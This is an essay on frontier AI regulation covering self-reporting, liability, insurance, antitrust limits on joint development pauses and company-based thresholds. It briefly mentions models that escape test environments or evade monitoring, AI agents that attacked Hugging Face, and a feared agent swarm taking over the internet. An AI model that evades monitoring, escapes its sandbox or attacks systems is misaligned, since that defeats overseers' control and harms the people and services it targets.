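In many of the environmental studies, the plants reported their own pollution, so some of the measured improvement may reflect less honest reporting. Shimshack describes a study in which higher state spending on the environment was associated with fewer serious violations but more record-keeping violations, possibly because some plants had stopped reporting the serious ones. SB 53 has the same weakness, since California learns of most incidents only if the developer reports them. Heavier fines could reduce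 reports without reducing incidents. A lighter penalty for companies that report promptly would help, as would giving the state its own way to detect incidents.

Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the paper industry has mills. All the large developers would notice a fine against one of them, which should help deter the others. But each would know exactly how its own case differed, and a regulator with five companies to watch cannot build a reputation through hundreds of routine cases. The EPA carried out 19,000 inspections in fiscal year 2011, while SB 53 does not provide for any.

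In his *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2019), Shimshack said that disclosure and voluntary programs can be effective alongside inspections and penalties, but not in place of them. He added that there was less evidence on these gentler tools than on inspections and penalties, and that it was more mixed. His testimony counts against California's approach to frontier AI, which relies mainly on disclosure.

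### What the studies jointly support

In four of the cases, a company or someone it paid produced the safety information, and the error became known only when someone obtained evidence from another source.

| Case | Who produced the information | What exposed the error | Closest AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | Auditors paid by the factory | Unannounced repeat readings | Developer-paid evaluators |
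| German banks | The banks' own models | Actual defaults and other banks' estimates | Safety frameworks |
| Volkswagen | Official tests that its software could recognize | University tests on the road | Published test results |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Two crashes | Self-certification |

The studies of Gujarat and Germany are more reliable evidence of how often companies deceive a regulator than the Volkswagen and Boeing cases. They measured whole groups of factories and banks, most of which were never involved in a scandal, whereas Volkswagen and Boeing are famous because they failed and so cannot show how common deception is. In both Gujarat and Germany, ordinary companies benefited from inaccurate information that the regulator had accepted.

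The evidence therefore supports giving AI regulators a source of information the developer does not control. Random repeat tests by evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays would most closely copy what worked in Gujarat. But better information reduced pollution there mainly at factories that faced serious penalties. In the American studies, actual fines changed conduct while notices did not. An AI audit law without credible penalties would probably make reports more honest but leave the models just as dangerous.

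None of these studies can show how much such a law would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Factories, banks and cars produce frequent, measurable results, so researchers could compare what companies reported with what happened. For AI, researchers can now make that comparison only for lesser failures, such as models that escape their test environments or evade monitoring. Regulators would need complete records of those failures to learn whether a rule was working.

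## Liability, insurance and agreements among rivals

American fines do little to deter frontier developers, so developers need another reason to adopt expensive safeguards. A legislature can make a company pay for the harm it causes or require it to insure against that harm. It can also allow or require rivals to adopt the same precaution together.

### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has reason to prevent it, even if no official knows which precautions would work. In his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell showed that the company's assets limit this incentive. A court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

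Let H be the harm from a disaster, A the company's assets and r the probability of the disaster. Society's expected loss is r × H, while the company's is

r × min(H, A)

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, the company has $100 billion, and a safeguard would halve the chance. The safeguard is worth $2.5 billion to society but only $500 million to the company. If the safeguard required a month's delay, the company would accept it if the delay cost $230 million, the lowest estimate for Anthropic. It would refuse if the delay cost $640 million, the middle estimate, even though the safeguard is worth almost four times that to society.

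Victims must also prove that a particular company's model caused their injury. Someone who builds a weapon may have used several models and a textbook, and the chat records may no longer exist. After a computer break-in, the victim may not know which company's agents were responsible. The table shows how a 40 percent chance of proving the case, or a liability shield like the one OpenAI backed in Illinois, would change the company's decision.

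| Company's position | Most it would pay for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| It can pay for all the harm | $2.5 billion |
| It has $100 billion | $500 million |
| It has $100 billion, and victims have a 40 percent chance of proving their case | $200 million |
| A shield protects it from claims over catastrophes | Nothing |

These figures assume that the company pays whenever its model causes harm. Under American injury law, a company more often pays only if it was careless, and Shavell found that this rule works better when companies have limited assets. In the example, a company without the safeguard faces an expected liability of $1 billion. If courts regard the $640 million safeguard as reasonable care, adopting it removes that liability, so the company adopts it. But frontier AI has no settled standard of care. A court would probably look at what other developers do, and if they all skip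 a safeguard, skipping it may seem reasonable.

A large disaster caused by Anthropic's own agents could leave the company less able to pay damages. Anthropic looks rich enough to pay for most disasters, since it was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price and had about $210 billion in cash and short-term investments after the flotation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Anthropic's agents did this, much of its market value would disappear before any court could award damages, because that value consists mostly of expected future profits.

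The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would add punitive damages when a small accident revealed a risk of harm too large for the company to pay for later. In one example, a disaster causes $400 billion more harm than the company's assets could cover. If 100 warning accidents happened for every such disaster, adding $4 billion in damages for each accident would restore the company's incentive to prevent the disaster. But the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so even the largest permissible award would have been small.

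Anthropic defended liability when it opposed the Illinois shield. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports Mark Zuckerberg's argument that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is a fair argument about harm to customers. But Hugging Face did not choose the agents that attacked it, and people harmed by a model they never used cannot punish its developer by buying from a competitor.

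### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can supply money that the developer lacks, but it can also make the developer less careful. Suppose the possible harm is $80 billion, which the company in the example could pay. Uninsured, it would spend up to $400 million on a safeguard that halves a 1 percent risk of that harm. If it buys full cover at a fixed premium, it gains nothing from the safeguard, and the insurer spreads the loss without reducing the risk. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer can check the safeguard and cut the premium by $400 million, the incentive returns.

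For the $500 billion disaster, insurance could improve on liability alone. At a price that matched the risk, a $300 billion policy would cost $3 billion without the safeguard and $1.5 billion with it. With the company's own exposure included, the safeguard would be worth $2 billion to the company, four times its value without insurance. But no purely profit-seeking company would buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of it would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

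This is why Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that governments would have to require the insurance. Trout examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. They can reduce harm by charging deductibles, monitoring customers, setting safety conditions, refusing claims from customers who break them, and paying for safety research. Trout finds the most room for improvement where a company's own incentives are badly distorted, especially for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than its customers.

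Trout argues that frontier AI meets that condition in several ways. Developers may be unable to pay for the largest disasters, and they are racing for market share. Each gets only part of the benefit of its own safety research, because competitors can use the results. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

Whether insurers would improve safety depends on the risk, the customer, the insurer and the market. Critics of using insurance as regulation cite insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Frontier AI would be prone to both problems, because models change quickly and insurers have no record of catastrophic losses on which to base prices. Insurers might also compete for developers by asking fewer questions, as evaluators paid by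 developers might.

Trout therefore recommends a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. The law would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, because the risk would then stay with them. Trout also favors rules under which one specified party pays and victims need not prove carelessness. These rules would give up the advantage that a negligence standard has when the liable party's assets are limited, but victims would not have to argue over reasonable care, and the insurer would know in advance whose accidents it covers.

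American nuclear operators already work under a similar arrangement. Each buys private cover, and if an accident costs more than that covers, they all contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of the others. But the law behind this arrangement also protects operators by capping the industry's total liability at about $16 billion.

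#### Insurers' retreat from AI

Insurers have been seeking to limit their exposure to AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times had earlier reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That amount would cover less than 0.1 percent of the losses from a $500 billion disaster.

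CBS News reports that Anthropic warns investors that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a strong objection to any large insurance mandate. Premiums under a smaller mandate would do little to encourage safety, since a developer with $10 billion of cover in the example would save only $50 million by adopting the safeguard.

An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter more than the premiums it charges. If a company could not release a model without insurance, a refusal would work like a stop order, which companies obey faster than they respond to fines. But the legislature would then have given a private body the power to block releases, and if the insurer were a mutual, the developers would own it. Because each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents, they would have reason to be strict with one another, though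 they might still be lenient about any practice they all shared.

Insurers that would sell the cover are natural supporters of a mandate. Trout works for one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though according to the paper the company did not fund the research. In a related 2023 proposal, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's leaders, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business.

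### Agreements among rivals

A company may accept a safeguard that its rivals also adopt even if it would refuse to adopt it alone, as the race between two equal firms illustrated. Anthropic has given rough numbers for this difference. On its own, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to research its successors. In the same November essay, Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These figures are the closest thing to a public statement of Anthropic's commercial limit, both alone and when its rivals must wait too. The longer figure is less reliable because proposing a long wait doesn't restrict Anthropic until a legislature adopts it.

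#### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are the classic example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

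Safety may not be a defense even if a court weighs the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition benefits the public.

Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a month's joint delay had cost Anthropic's customers about $280 million, or 5 percent of what they paid that month. The damages would be about $850 million, more than three times the profit Anthropic would lose from the cheapest delay. If Anthropic delayed the same model alone, it would owe nothing under Section 1.

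Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The table compares versions of the scheme with a pause required by law.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Rivals may continue |
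| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Companies formally agree to pause | High | A court may condemn it outright |
| A statute requires the pause | Low | Congress has to pass it |

Firm commitments, verification and penalties make an agreement more likely to hold, but they also give a plaintiff proof that an agreement exists.

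Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the companies harmed themselves by talking about slowing down. He says they could have emphasized writing safety protocols together and described delayed releases as a side effect.

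A safety agreement can also hold back progress on safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and agreed not to do better than the law required. A common AI standard would carry the same danger if companies treated it as the most they should do.

#### What the companies asked for

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of his proposal within hours.

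PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls the request narrow and says it concerned safety measures. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver on a narrow subject can still have broad effects, since the pace of development affects nearly everything these companies sell.

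OpenAI took a different position. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three were also working on an industry standards body. Lehane's view is compatible with Amodei's if the talks covered safety practices but not limits on development.

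Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower bill that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. Even if it passed, an exemption for sharing information would not cover a joint pause.

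#### The replies from Washington

Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern.

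Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq notes that this model suits technical warnings but does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials' reassurance therefore applies mainly to cooperation that was already fairly safe. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that an older statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

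Critics see the request as an attempt to build a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly, and Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown protects whoever is ahead. AI Central adds that a company helping to set a safety threshold influences when its competitors' models can pass it.

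On September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public endorsements of it. Same-day endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs may lose. But the complaint will probably lead company lawyers to advise executives to say less to rivals about slowing down.

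#### Checking that rivals comply

Each company would still have reason to cheat. In the earlier example of two equal firms, a firm gained 0.15 by skipping the safeguard while its rival adopted it, and lost 0.06 if both then abandoned it. If the firms faced this choice every month, cooperation would have to break down for at least two and a half months to outweigh the gain from one month of undetected cheating. A company that expected the race to end soon would have little reason to fear that breakdown, so an agreement needs quick detection, outside penalties or both.

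Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the main means of detection. They could see from inside a laboratory whether a training run had stopped. Outsiders watching only a data center's electricity use could not easily tell, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Under a private agreement, an evaluator who found a breach could report it but not punish it.

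The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That would give Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy, the same conflict that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. The magazine also objects that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, though that connection is more distant than a direct payment.

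#### Companies outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement does not bind a company that refuses to join, and Zuckerberg did not endorse the call for a slowdown. Companies that do join can wait only as long as they stay ahead of those that don't. Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. A statute would largely solve the antitrust problem too, since a company that obeys a legal requirement is not conspiring with its competitors.

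An American statute could not stop work at a laboratory in China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China responded with hostility; a state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. He also judges that China is far enough behind that the West could slow down and keep its lead. If he is right, the West could wait two or three months without China's agreement and stay ahead, but it might lose its lead if it waited much longer.

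Some critics think even a binding slowdown would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November proposals by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban would go well beyond the slowdown Amodei supports.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A statute that binds every frontier developer has to define which companies count as frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that coverage should depend on a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, and not on the computing power used to train a particular model.

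They object to computing thresholds mainly because the thresholds increasingly measure the wrong thing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. If states made different choices, the law might cover a model in one state but not in another.

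These uncertainties make a training threshold easy to avoid. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research and plans a model slightly above the threshold. It could escape the rule by cutting the model's training by 1 or 2 percent, with almost no loss of performance. But it would have to cut its research spending by two-thirds to escape a rule that covers any company spending more than $1 billion a year, which would cost it far more than complying with almost any safety duty.

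A company could still try to avoid a spending rule by dividing its research among affiliates or recording some of it as another kind of expense. A pending Senate bill, S. 5601, addresses the first tactic. It would impose security reporting on large Pentagon suppliers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, the bill counts affiliates' spending and also covers suppliers that use a model from a company that meets the spending test.

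How a law combines its thresholds also affects how easily companies can avoid it. A company can avoid California's heaviest duties by staying below either the computing or the revenue threshold. It could avoid evaluations under the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, by staying below either of that bill's financial thresholds. Anthropic's June framework is harder to avoid because it covers a company with a large enough model if the company meets *either* financial threshold.

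Regulating the company is also well suited to dangers that arise before a model is released. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let the rules cover all of a developer's activities, including how it protects research secrets and guards against insider sabotage. Models used only by the company's staff would be easier to cover, because the developer's duties would not depend on selling them.

The approach works less well against a small developer with a dangerous model. A laboratory that discovers a much more efficient training method, or trains its model on the outputs of a larger rival's model, could match a frontier system while spending far less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules based on models and uses should still have some role. A law could cover developers that spend more than the threshold and add smaller ones when tests showed their models had a dangerous capability,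 though someone would first have to run those tests.
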